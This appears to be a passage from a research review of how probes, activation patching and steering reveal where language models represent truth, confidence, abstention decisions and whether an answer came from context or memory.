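An earlier paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), argued for a truthfulness signal shared across tasks. A probe trained on TruthfulQA for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets at once raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset were enough, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

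This result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' finding of several signals. The probe that Liu and colleagues trained on many datasets takes the combined outputs of many attention heads as its input and separates right answers from wrong ones with a hyperplane, the flat boundary θ·h + b = 0. If one head separates true from false facts and another separates good from bad summaries, a single hyperplane can give weight to both. One boundary that works on many tasks therefore need not correspond to one internal notion of truth. For some datasets, language models wrote the wrong answers, so the probe may also have learned to recognize their writing style.

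### Statements the model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to three common assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, that correct labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal is at the last token. The consistency loss of Burns and colleagues builds in the first assumption by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. But a model may have no information about either. For instance, it may never have encountered the city of Bissau, so its hidden states could represent the false claim that the city is in Congo as neither true nor false.

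To test such cases, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added these to true and false statements about cities, drugs and words, and tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even when an added procedure let them return "neither". A probe trained on all three kinds of statement, which also learns which tokens carry the signal, classified statements better and transferred better to the other datasets.

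The invented statements are an imperfect substitute for real facts the model doesn't know. A probe could label a statement "neither" because "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string, and might then fail on a real city that the model has read about without learning its location. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation.

They also find that the "true" and "false" directions aren't exact opposites, and infer that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. But each direction separates one class from both of the others, which could produce the same result even if the encoding were symmetric. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 2), in equal numbers, so that truth and falsehood are symmetric. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class gives (1.5, −1) for "true" and (−1.5, −1)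 for "false", and the cosine of these directions is −0.38, not −1. The finding is therefore good evidence of a third signal, but weaker evidence that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

### Following a probe through a conversation

A probe that predicts correctness might track truth or something that usually accompanies it. To separate these, Tran fitted a probe to the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of a model's first answer, then froze it and applied it again after the user replied. The user asked again, agreed with the answer, or called it wrong and supplied a wrong or correct alternative. On 200 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its errors when the user only asked again and 65 of them when the user supplied the right answer.

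A truth probe's score should rise only when an answer becomes right. The score of Tran's probe rose by 0.64 on average for wrong answers that became right after the user's correction, but it also rose by 0.38 for the 81 answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, the score fell by about 0.35. A truth probe's score would fall there too, so the evidence that this probe doesn't measure truth comes from the answers that stayed wrong. Tran concludes that on this model the score follows the answer the model keeps, and calls it a persistence readout.

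Regression to the mean seems unlikely to explain the rise in low scores, because it should also have lowered the high scores of right answers. The average change over all 200 questions was 0.15, which leaves an average change of almost zero for the 119 answers outside the group that stayed wrong. Nearly all of those 119 were right both times.

These averages come from questions used to fit the probe. Tran therefore refitted it in five rounds, each time leaving out every answer to the test questions. For Qwen2.5-7B answers that stayed wrong, the score still rose by 0.32, both when the user asked again and when the user agreed. No probe fitted to shuffled labels produced a rise that large. After Tran cut off text that Llama-3-8B had generated past the end of its answers, the rises for that model were 0.20 and 0.12, which gives the result some support.

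The result did not hold on the other four models. The score rose on Qwen2-7B, but the rises were small enough to be chance. It fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and on Qwen2.5-14B it fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. Yet on the questions used for fitting, the score had risen in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The claim about persistence failed even though the probes still worked on held-out first answers, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.85 across the models.

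It is also unclear why the score rises on Qwen2.5-7B. Changes in wording don't explain it, because the score also rose for the 67 wrong answers that the model repeated exactly. But the second answer follows a longer conversation, which could shift the hidden states by itself. Tran tried to reread the answers without the conversation, but the procedure didn't reproduce the original hidden states closely enough to be informative. The analysis is exploratory, since the results supported neither of Tran's two preregistered hypotheses.

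### Four measures of confidence

Tran compared the probe with three other measures on the same conversations. Verbalized confidence is the number the model states when asked. Sequence likelihood is the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its answer and asked whether it is true. The table shows each measure's average change on Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of reply, and its AUROC before and after the user pushed a wrong answer. The probe's average changes, unlike its AUROCs, don't come from held-out questions.

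| Measure | User asks again | User agrees | User gives wrong answer | User gives right answer | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

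Likelihood, the probe and P(True) ranked the first answers equally well, so researchers testing only single answers might have treated them as interchangeable. After the wrong suggestion, only P(True) ranked answers as well as before. Verbalized confidence fell even when the user's correction raised accuracy from about 59% to 85%.

Changes in calibration also depend on how confidence is measured. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. After a wrong suggestion, this error fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbalized confidence but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood. The drop for verbalized confidence was not much of an improvement, since the model's stated confidence was still about 0.3 below its accuracy.

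The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On four other models, P(True) also barely moved when the user asked again, but the average probe score fell on three of them. The measures still disagreed, so a result about one kind of confidence shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

### Readable information may go unused

A probe can predict whether an answer is correct even if the model never evaluates that answer. If a model makes more mistakes about obscure people, and its hidden states reflect how familiar a name is, a probe could predict errors by reading familiarity. It would give a low score to an answer about Clara Wendt, and the warning would be useful, although the model had not compared Vienna with Graz.

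Even information about the specific answer may have no effect on the output. For example, a hidden state could have two coordinates, where the later layers use only the first to choose the next token, and the second is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A probe on the second coordinate would have an AUROC of 1, but changing that coordinate would not change the output. Real networks don't separate information this neatly, but training a probe doesn't test which information the later layers use.

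In the Blaenavon example, the model wrote "Caerleon" 29 times although the probe could identify the better answer, so the model may not have been using the signal. Orgad and colleagues suggest another possibility, that mechanisms favoring likely text override those favoring truth. In that case the model would use the signal but give it too little weight. The probe's accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

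A direction that predicts truth well need not be the one that affects the output most. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added probe directions to hidden states, an intervention called steering. A two-class probe that classified and transferred less well than their own three-class probe shifted the model's predictions almost as much. Tran ran no steering or patching experiments, so does not claim that the persistence readout influences the answer.

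## Testing where confidence is computed and used

A probe can't show whether later layers use the information it detects, so researchers also change hidden states and record what happens to the output. They first did this for the truth of simple statements, and in 2026 for a model's stated confidence and its decision whether to answer.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, for instance one in which the model can see its answer and one in which an average of other answers has replaced it. The researcher copies one hidden state at a time from the intact run into the corrupted one. If the output moves back toward that of the intact run, the transplanted state contained enough information to move it. A common measure is

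recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

If the model's stated confidence is 0.95 in the intact run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.27 after patching, the patch recovers 24% of the drop. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map that looks like a probe's, but shows how much each location influences the output rather than what information can be read from it.

Conversely, researchers can replace a state in an intact run with an uninformative one, usually an average over many prompts. If the output changes, the model was using something at that location. This is called ablation or noising.

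Patching moves everything in the hidden state at once, including the topic and wording of the answer. Steering is more selective. The researcher subtracts the average hidden state of low-confidence examples from that of high-confidence ones to get a vector v, then adds a multiple of it to a new hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv

If v represents confidence and the model uses it, a positive α should raise the model's confidence and a negative α should lower it. The result depends on the examples used to compute v, because v contains every average difference between the two groups.

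### Truth at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 two statements labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by the unlabeled claim that Chicago is in Canada. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the claim true. They copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much each one raised the log-probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

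Three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The states over the city's name probably encode which city it is. The states at the end of the prompt encode the verdict, since the model's output layer turns them directly into words such as "true". Marks and Tegmark propose that the third group, over the last word of the claim and the period after it, stores whether the claim is true.

Patching alone doesn't establish this, because the state at the period might contain only the city and the country, with later layers making the comparison. But when Marks and Tegmark gave the model statements with no labels and no request for a verdict, the states at the period for true statements still separated from those for false ones along a few directions. The separation doesn't simply reflect how likely the text is, because among statements containing "not", the false ones are often more likely. For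 the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of negated statements about cities correlated at −0.63 with their log-probability.

Marks and Tegmark also found that a direction can be good for reading truth without being the best one for changing it. Probes built from the difference between the average true and false states were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their directions had more effect on the model's output. To see how this can happen, suppose truth t, which is +1 or −1, shifts a hidden state along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature f shifts it along (1, 1), so the state is (t + f, f). A probe with weights (1, −1) gives (t + f) − f = t, which is exactly the truth value. But adding (1, −1) to the state raises t by 2 and also lowers f by 1. The difference between the average true and false states is (2, 0), and adding it changes only t.

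### Shifting attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where to steer. They took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA with their true and false answers, and trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B at the last token of each answer. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best one, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the validation examples correctly. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model wrote each token of a new answer, added

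α · σ · θ

to the output of each selected head. Here θ is the head's direction toward true answers, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A probe's accuracy couldn't have predicted a gain of this size, but the gain doesn't show that the model used its knowledge more. This benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so more cautious answers would also raise the score. Li and colleagues therefore also score how informative the answers are, and find that truthfulness and helpfulness trade off as α increases. They make no claim about how the intervention affects the model's internal representations.

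### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model is asked how confident it is, it might compute its confidence then, from the question and answer, or it might retrieve an assessment it had already computed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, using trivia questions. The prompt gives the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because attention runs only backward, the hidden state at the newline directly after the answer can't depend on the request that follows it.

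The steering vector was the average hidden state of 25 "Almost certain" answers minus that of 25 "No chance" answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects stated confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where the model is about to state its confidence, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions, even though probes could read both correctness and stated confidence there, which is direct evidence that readable information can go unused.

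In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's token embeddings with averages lowered stated confidence to the bottom class. Restoring only the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none of it.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the restored state contained the answer itself or an assessment of it by moving the newline's state from one question to another. States from low-confidence answers lowered the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised its stated confidence in a low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had smaller effects. These results rule out a signal tied to one particular answer, but the newline's state could still contain information used to compute confidence, such as the familiarity of the topic, which later layers turn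 into a judgment.

To trace the signal, they shortened the request to a single line asking for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. This order of layers fits a signal that the model computes at the newline and retrieves later. But the digit stayed the same in roughly four out of five cases, so other routes must contribute.

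The experiments support a narrower claim than Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the model computes confidence automatically while it answers. In the runs they altered, the model was reading a finished answer in a prompt that opened by identifying the answer as its own. When the model originally wrote the answers, the prompt began with instructions about confidence. In these prompts, the confidence signal exists before the request for confidence, but it may not arise in an ordinary conversation where nothing suggests that the model will have to assess itself.

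### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence is simply a readout of the probabilities with which the model produced its answer. They summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean and minimum, and used them to predict stated confidence. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence (R² = 0.10). Adding the newline's hidden state at layer 40 increased R² by 0.38.

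The model's stated confidence therefore depends on information that a linear combination of these summaries doesn't capture. But steering the newline worked best at layers well before layer 40, so the information that the regression found at layer 40 may not be what influenced the output.

The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe the newline's signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The signal does appear to contain information that the token probabilities don't, but these figures give no reason to think it's more accurate.

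### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence affects what a model does. The researchers turned hard factual questions into multiple-choice ones with four options. Models first had to choose an option, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them.

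Confidence in the first round was measured as the probability of the chosen option, after the logits were rescaled so that probabilities matched accuracy on separate questions. This calibrated confidence predicted GPT-4o's later abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Adding the model's stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, although stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

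To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B at the colon after the word "Answer", the last token before its answer. They computed the steering vector from activations on 25 questions where the best option was far more probable than abstaining, minus activations on 25 questions where the margin was small. The table shows the results for 500 other questions, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

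| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 14% |
| Strongest toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 43% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering toward high confidence made it answer many more questions, but slightly less accurately.

The effect is large, but the way the vector was built makes it hard to interpret. A vector that only meant "pick an answer, not option 5" would produce the same result. Kumaran and colleagues used this contrast so that the vector would come from the situation in which they applied it. They also estimate that 67.1% of the effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But a model that always picks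 its most probable option abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every answer, so the shift in probability is almost the same as the decision it's supposed to explain. A vector from the first round, when there was no option to abstain, would have been a stronger test.

Another experiment changed the instructions rather than the hidden states. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-round confidence still predicted which questions it would skip. Given the same instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Whether a model acts on its confidence evidently depends on how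 the prompt is worded.

They also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states at the last token before its answer in the first round:

| What the probe predicted | Best result |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | R² = 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | R² = 0.39 |
| Correctness | AUROC = 0.59 |

The two measures have different scales, so 0.58 and 0.59 aren't comparable. The last row can be fairly compared with Gemma's calibrated confidence, which predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. The hidden state contains a good deal of information about how sure Gemma will be, but not much about whether it will be right. The link with correctness isn't weak in every language model, since GPT-4o's calibrated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 on questions from the same source.

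### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it sound sure of wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they wrote a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They measured confidence at the last token of the request, as the average logit for high numbers such as 80 and 90 minus the average for low ones such as 10 and 20. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

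Qwen has more than 500,000 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, too many to patch one by one, so Zhao and colleagues estimated each connection's effect from gradients. They averaged the gradient over five steps between the two runs, as integrated gradients does, and multiplied it by the change in the sending component's output. In Qwen, the highest scores went mostly to feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 also ranked high.

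Interventions confirmed most of these estimates. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the confidence measure by 74% to 79%. However, replacing the outputs of several early feed-forward blocks in Llama one at a time had no effect, despite their high gradient scores.

The most informative control varied the inserted answer. Qwen had wrongly answered "architect" when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the substitutes were "politician" (the correct answer), "political leader", "priest" and "board game". The table gives the average change in the confidence measure across the cases studied.

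| Inserted answer | Change in confidence measure |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Another name for the correct answer | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount, whether or not it was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components signal confidence in what the model said, largely regardless of whether it's true. The result resembles one in *Not One Belief*, where the probe's score followed the answer that one model kept.

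The conclusion applies to only part of the data, because Zhao and colleagues selected wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence. For other wrong answers, the truth raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The selected cases show how a model can be confidently wrong, but not that stated confidence is generally insensitive to the truth.

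Steering the ten most important components away from overconfidence also improved calibration. On one set of questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. Much of this improvement could come from lowering confidence on all answers alike. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on labeled examples did better for Llama, with an error of 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present steering as a complement to such methods, without claiming to outperform them, because it changes the model's internal computation instead of adjusting the numbers it states. They take the improvement as further evidence that these components cause overconfidence.

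### Conflict or different stages?

The three studies of 2026 find confidence in different places, but they also changed different outputs.

| Study | Model | Position | Layers with the strongest effects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B | Newline after the answer | 21–25 of 62 | Confidence class |
| | | Colon before the stated confidence | 30–35 of 62 | Confidence class |
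| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | Gemma 3 27B | Colon before the answer | About 31 of 62 | Answering or abstaining |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Last token of the confidence request | Mostly 24–35 of 36 | High or low numbers |

The clearest apparent conflict concerns the colon before the answer in Gemma. In the abstention study, steering at that colon changed abstention by almost 60 percentage points. In the study of stated confidence, steering, patching and ablation at the corresponding colon had no effect on stated confidence. The tasks explain most of the difference. In the abstention study, the four options came before the colon, and the model made its choice at that token. In the stated-confidence study, the model still had to write a free-text answer after the colon and assess it later. The abstention colon therefore plays the same role as the colon before stated confidence,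 because each is the last token before the output that the researchers measured.

Zhao and colleagues also studied this last stage. Their result could describe how a model turns an earlier assessment into a number, while the newline experiments describe that assessment itself. If so, a model could assess its answer reasonably well and still be biased toward high numbers when it states its confidence.

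They may still disagree about what the earlier assessment contains. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of the answer's quality, but they always used the model's own answers, so their experiments can't separate quality from commitment to an answer. Researchers could help settle this by giving Gemma correct answers and plausible wrong answers that it didn't write, and comparing the states at the newline. Model size may also matter, since Gemma has nine times as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter models.

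*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that accuracy and verbalized confidence lie along nearly orthogonal directions. If two directions are exactly orthogonal, moving a hidden state along one doesn't change its position along the other. Steering could then make a model sound more confident without changing a correctness probe's output at that layer. The two signals can still be correlated, however. For example, if right answers lie at (1, 1) and wrong ones at (−1, −1), the axes are orthogonal but the two coordinates are always equal.

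### Recognizing a name

A model may also represent whether it recognizes the person or thing in a question before it has an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 models, they found some features that are active for names the model can recall facts about and others that are active for unfamiliar names. Steering with these features made the chat model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

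*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a compatible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Features that favor declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names and answers suppress them. When asked which sport each person plays, the model answers basketball for Michael Jordan but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model gave a fabricated answer.

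The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Similarly, a model trained on many texts about the botanist Clara Wendt, but none that gave her birthplace, might recognize her name, suppress its default refusal and output "Vienna" as the most likely city for an Austrian scientist. The answer would show no sign of doubt, because the model's recognition was accurate but applied only to her name.

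### What interventions can miss

If an intervention creates a hidden state that the model never produces by itself, the output could reflect general disruption. Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within the natural range, but by their own figures, the stronger of their two main steering settings did not. Between ordinary prompts, hidden states at the newline in layer 25 mostly had cosines of at least 0.998, or angles of at most about 4 degrees. The stronger setting moved states to cosines of 0.992 and 0.994 with their originals, or as much as 7 degrees away. The weaker setting stayed within the range. The same strong steering at the next token moved its hidden state equally far without changing confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the main result.

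Backup pathways cause the opposite error, since a model may use a signal and still give the same output after a researcher removes it. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping the newline's state changed stated confidence, but ablating it did not. Probes could read confidence at many points in the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model probably had other copies to use. Leave-one-out has the same problem when a prompt contains duplicate sentences. Overlap can also make the separate effects of components add up to more than their combined effect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the separate effects of ten components summed to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered the confidence measure by only 8.5.

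Finally, an intervention shows only how a hidden state affects the output the researcher measures. The colon before a free-text answer did not affect the confidence Gemma stated later, even though the model's first answer token comes directly from the hidden state at that colon. Even for a single output, the result can depend on the wording of the prompt. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about a fifth of Gemma's replies when the request was one line long. It had no effect when the prompt included the full list of ten confidence classes, probably because the signal could reach the colon through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

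## Whether the answer came from the context or from memory

Source attribution means deciding whether an answer drew on contextual or parametric knowledge. This is a separate question from whether the answer is correct, although both can use the same hidden states and the same kind of probe. Suppose Clara Wendt was born in Graz, but a passage says she was born in Linz. If the model repeats the passage, the right label is "context" and the answer is false. If it ignores the passage and recalls Graz, the label is "memory" and the answer is true. If it guesses Vienna from associations learned in training, the label is still "memory", but the answer is false.

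Removal scores do little better than chance at identifying whether an answer came from the context or from memory, so researchers have looked for this information inside the network. The main difficulty is getting training labels, because a reference answer can show whether "Graz" is correct but not where the model got it.

### Forcing a single source

AttriWiki, the data pipeline that Brink and colleagues built, gets its labels by limiting the model to one source. It starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o-mini selects up to three names from each passage. Three prompts test whether the target model knows a name: a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember it, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name first appears.

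If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know the name, GPT-4o-mini leaves it in and removes a different name, so both kinds of passage are edited. The model then completes an unfinished sentence at the end of the prompt, such as "The author of *Frankenstein* is named". No passage contains a planted falsehood, so the model never has to choose between conflicting claims. The pipeline produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models.

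Brink and colleagues recorded the hidden states of every layer at two positions, the first token the model generated and the last token of the name. Their main probe learns how much each layer should count:

h̄ = Σₗ αₗhₗ, p = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, the weights αₗ are positive and sum to 1, and p is the probability that the answer came from memory. A larger version replaces the linear step with a small two-layer network. The training and test examples came from different articles.

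The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "context" and "memory", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Guessing gives about 0.5. The top two rows are baselines that use only the text of the passage.

| What the classifier reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the passage | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Another model's embedding of the passage | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
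| First generated token, final layer, linear | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| First generated token, all layers, linear | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| First generated token, all layers, network | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| Last token of name, all layers, linear | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Last token of name, all layers, network | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

Combining layers helps much more than adding a network. At the first generated token, the linear probe gave the most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 19 of 32 in Mistral and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen. The last token of the name gives better results, but using it requires finding the name in the reply. Brink and colleagues therefore used the first generated token for their other tests, which include wrong answers.

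### Source or repetition?

The text-only baselines beat guessing because the two kinds of passage differ slightly in vocabulary. Passages for unknown names more often contain terms such as "born in", while those for known names tend to contain general words such as "countries". The hidden states clearly add a lot of information beyond these differences in vocabulary.

However, none of these baselines tests whether the model's answer appears in the passage. This simpler rule would be almost perfect on AttriWiki because, by construction, the name is in every "context" passage and in no "memory" passage. A probe could score just as well by detecting that the model is repeating an earlier word, without detecting where the information came from.

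Tests on other datasets help separate these explanations. SQuAD questions come with a paragraph containing the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only those the model couldn't answer without it. WebQuestions questions come without a paragraph. The researchers also paired facts the model knew with unrelated SQuAD paragraphs, and in a decoy version the unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer. The table shows how often the linear probe predicted the intended source, and whether two simple rules would predict it too.

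| Test | Intended source | Probe's accuracy | Rule: "there is a passage" | Rule: "the answer is in the passage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Context | 0.92–0.996 | Right | Right |
| WebQuestions | Memory | 0.955–0.996 | Right | Right |
| Known fact, unrelated passage | Memory | 0.92 | Wrong | Right |
| Known fact, decoy passage | Memory | 0.724 | Wrong | Wrong |

The high accuracy on SQuAD and WebQuestions doesn't show whether the probes detect an answer's source or only whether the answer repeats text from the context, since either rule would produce it. Only the decoy test, which Brink and colleagues report for Llama alone, separates the two, using answers that come from memory but also happen to appear in the context. The linear probe still classifies 72% of these as coming from memory, so it must use something besides repetition, but the coincidental match misleads it in the rest.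 The larger network falls to 0.541, although it was slightly better on AttriWiki itself.

Some of the decoy errors may not be errors, because Brink and colleagues didn't verify that the decoy paragraphs were irrelevant. The name's appearance in a decoy could have made the model more likely to produce it, in which case the context did contribute. The same ambiguity affects the 87.1% of answers that the probe assigned to the context although memory would have been enough. Models may well use the passage rather than memory in such cases, but a probe that is partly sensitive to repetition would give a high figure even if they didn't.

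### Wrong source, wrong answer

Brink and colleagues tested whether using the wrong source leads to errors by giving the model SQuAD questions in two situations. In one, the model had the answer in memory but received a random paragraph, so it needed to use its memory. In the other, it didn't have the answer in memory but received the original paragraph, so it needed to use the context. The probe then labeled the source of each reply.

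Compared with cases where the probe indicated the right source, errors were up to about 70% more common when the model needed memory but the probe indicated context, and about 30% more common when the model needed context but the probe indicated memory. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase could mean an error rate of 51% instead of 30%.

The 30% increase in errors is surprisingly small. If a model couldn't answer a question without the paragraph and then ignored the paragraph, it should be wrong almost every time. A 30% increase would then imply that about three-quarters of the answers with the right source were wrong too. It seems more likely that the probe labeled some answers "memory" when the model had taken them from the paragraph. The result is also a correlation, since the researchers didn't switch the source and check whether the answer changed.

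Many answers were wrong even when they came from the right source, because a model can read the relevant paragraph and pick the wrong phrase from it. Suppose 900 answers use the right source and 30% of them are wrong, while 100 use the wrong source and 51% of them are wrong. A detector that perfectly identified the source would catch 51 errors and miss 270. Brink and colleagues therefore describe source attribution as one diagnostic among others, not a complete error detector.

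### Labels from planted conflicts

An older way to get labels is to contradict what the model has learned and see which version it repeats. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, recorded a model's own answers to simple factual prompts, then replaced each answer with one to which the model had assigned a very low probability. A prompt might state that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, then begin the same sentence again and leave the country blank. The researchers labeled the reply "context" if the model answered "Japan" and "memory" if it gave its original answer, and they discarded all other replies.

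The researchers trained linear probes on four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and always tested them on a type of relation missing from the probes' training data. The best probe reached 87% accuracy, in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, at the last token of the repeated relation ("is a citizen of"). This figure is imprecise because the models used the context far more often than memory, so the researchers had to discard most of the "context" examples to balance the classes. Accuracy depended on which examples they kept, with a standard deviation of 11 points in some cases.

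At the planted word, before the prompt's request for an answer, a probe could already partly predict whether the answer would come from the context or from memory. The model can't have retrieved its answer by then, so the probe may be predicting whether the model will accept the false claim. It could do this from the subject's familiarity, because the models answered from memory more often for subjects that appear frequently in a large body of training text. As a control, Tighidet and colleagues probed the first token of the prompt, where accuracy was no better than chance. But that token is often only a fragment of the subject's name, so the control doesn't rule out familiarity. Probing the last token of the name, which comes before the false claim, would have been a stricter test.

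Brink and colleagues object that such labels conflate where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a conflict. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover cases where context and memory agree or are unrelated. These cases matter in practice because most documents retrieved by a search system aren't designed to contradict what the model has memorized.

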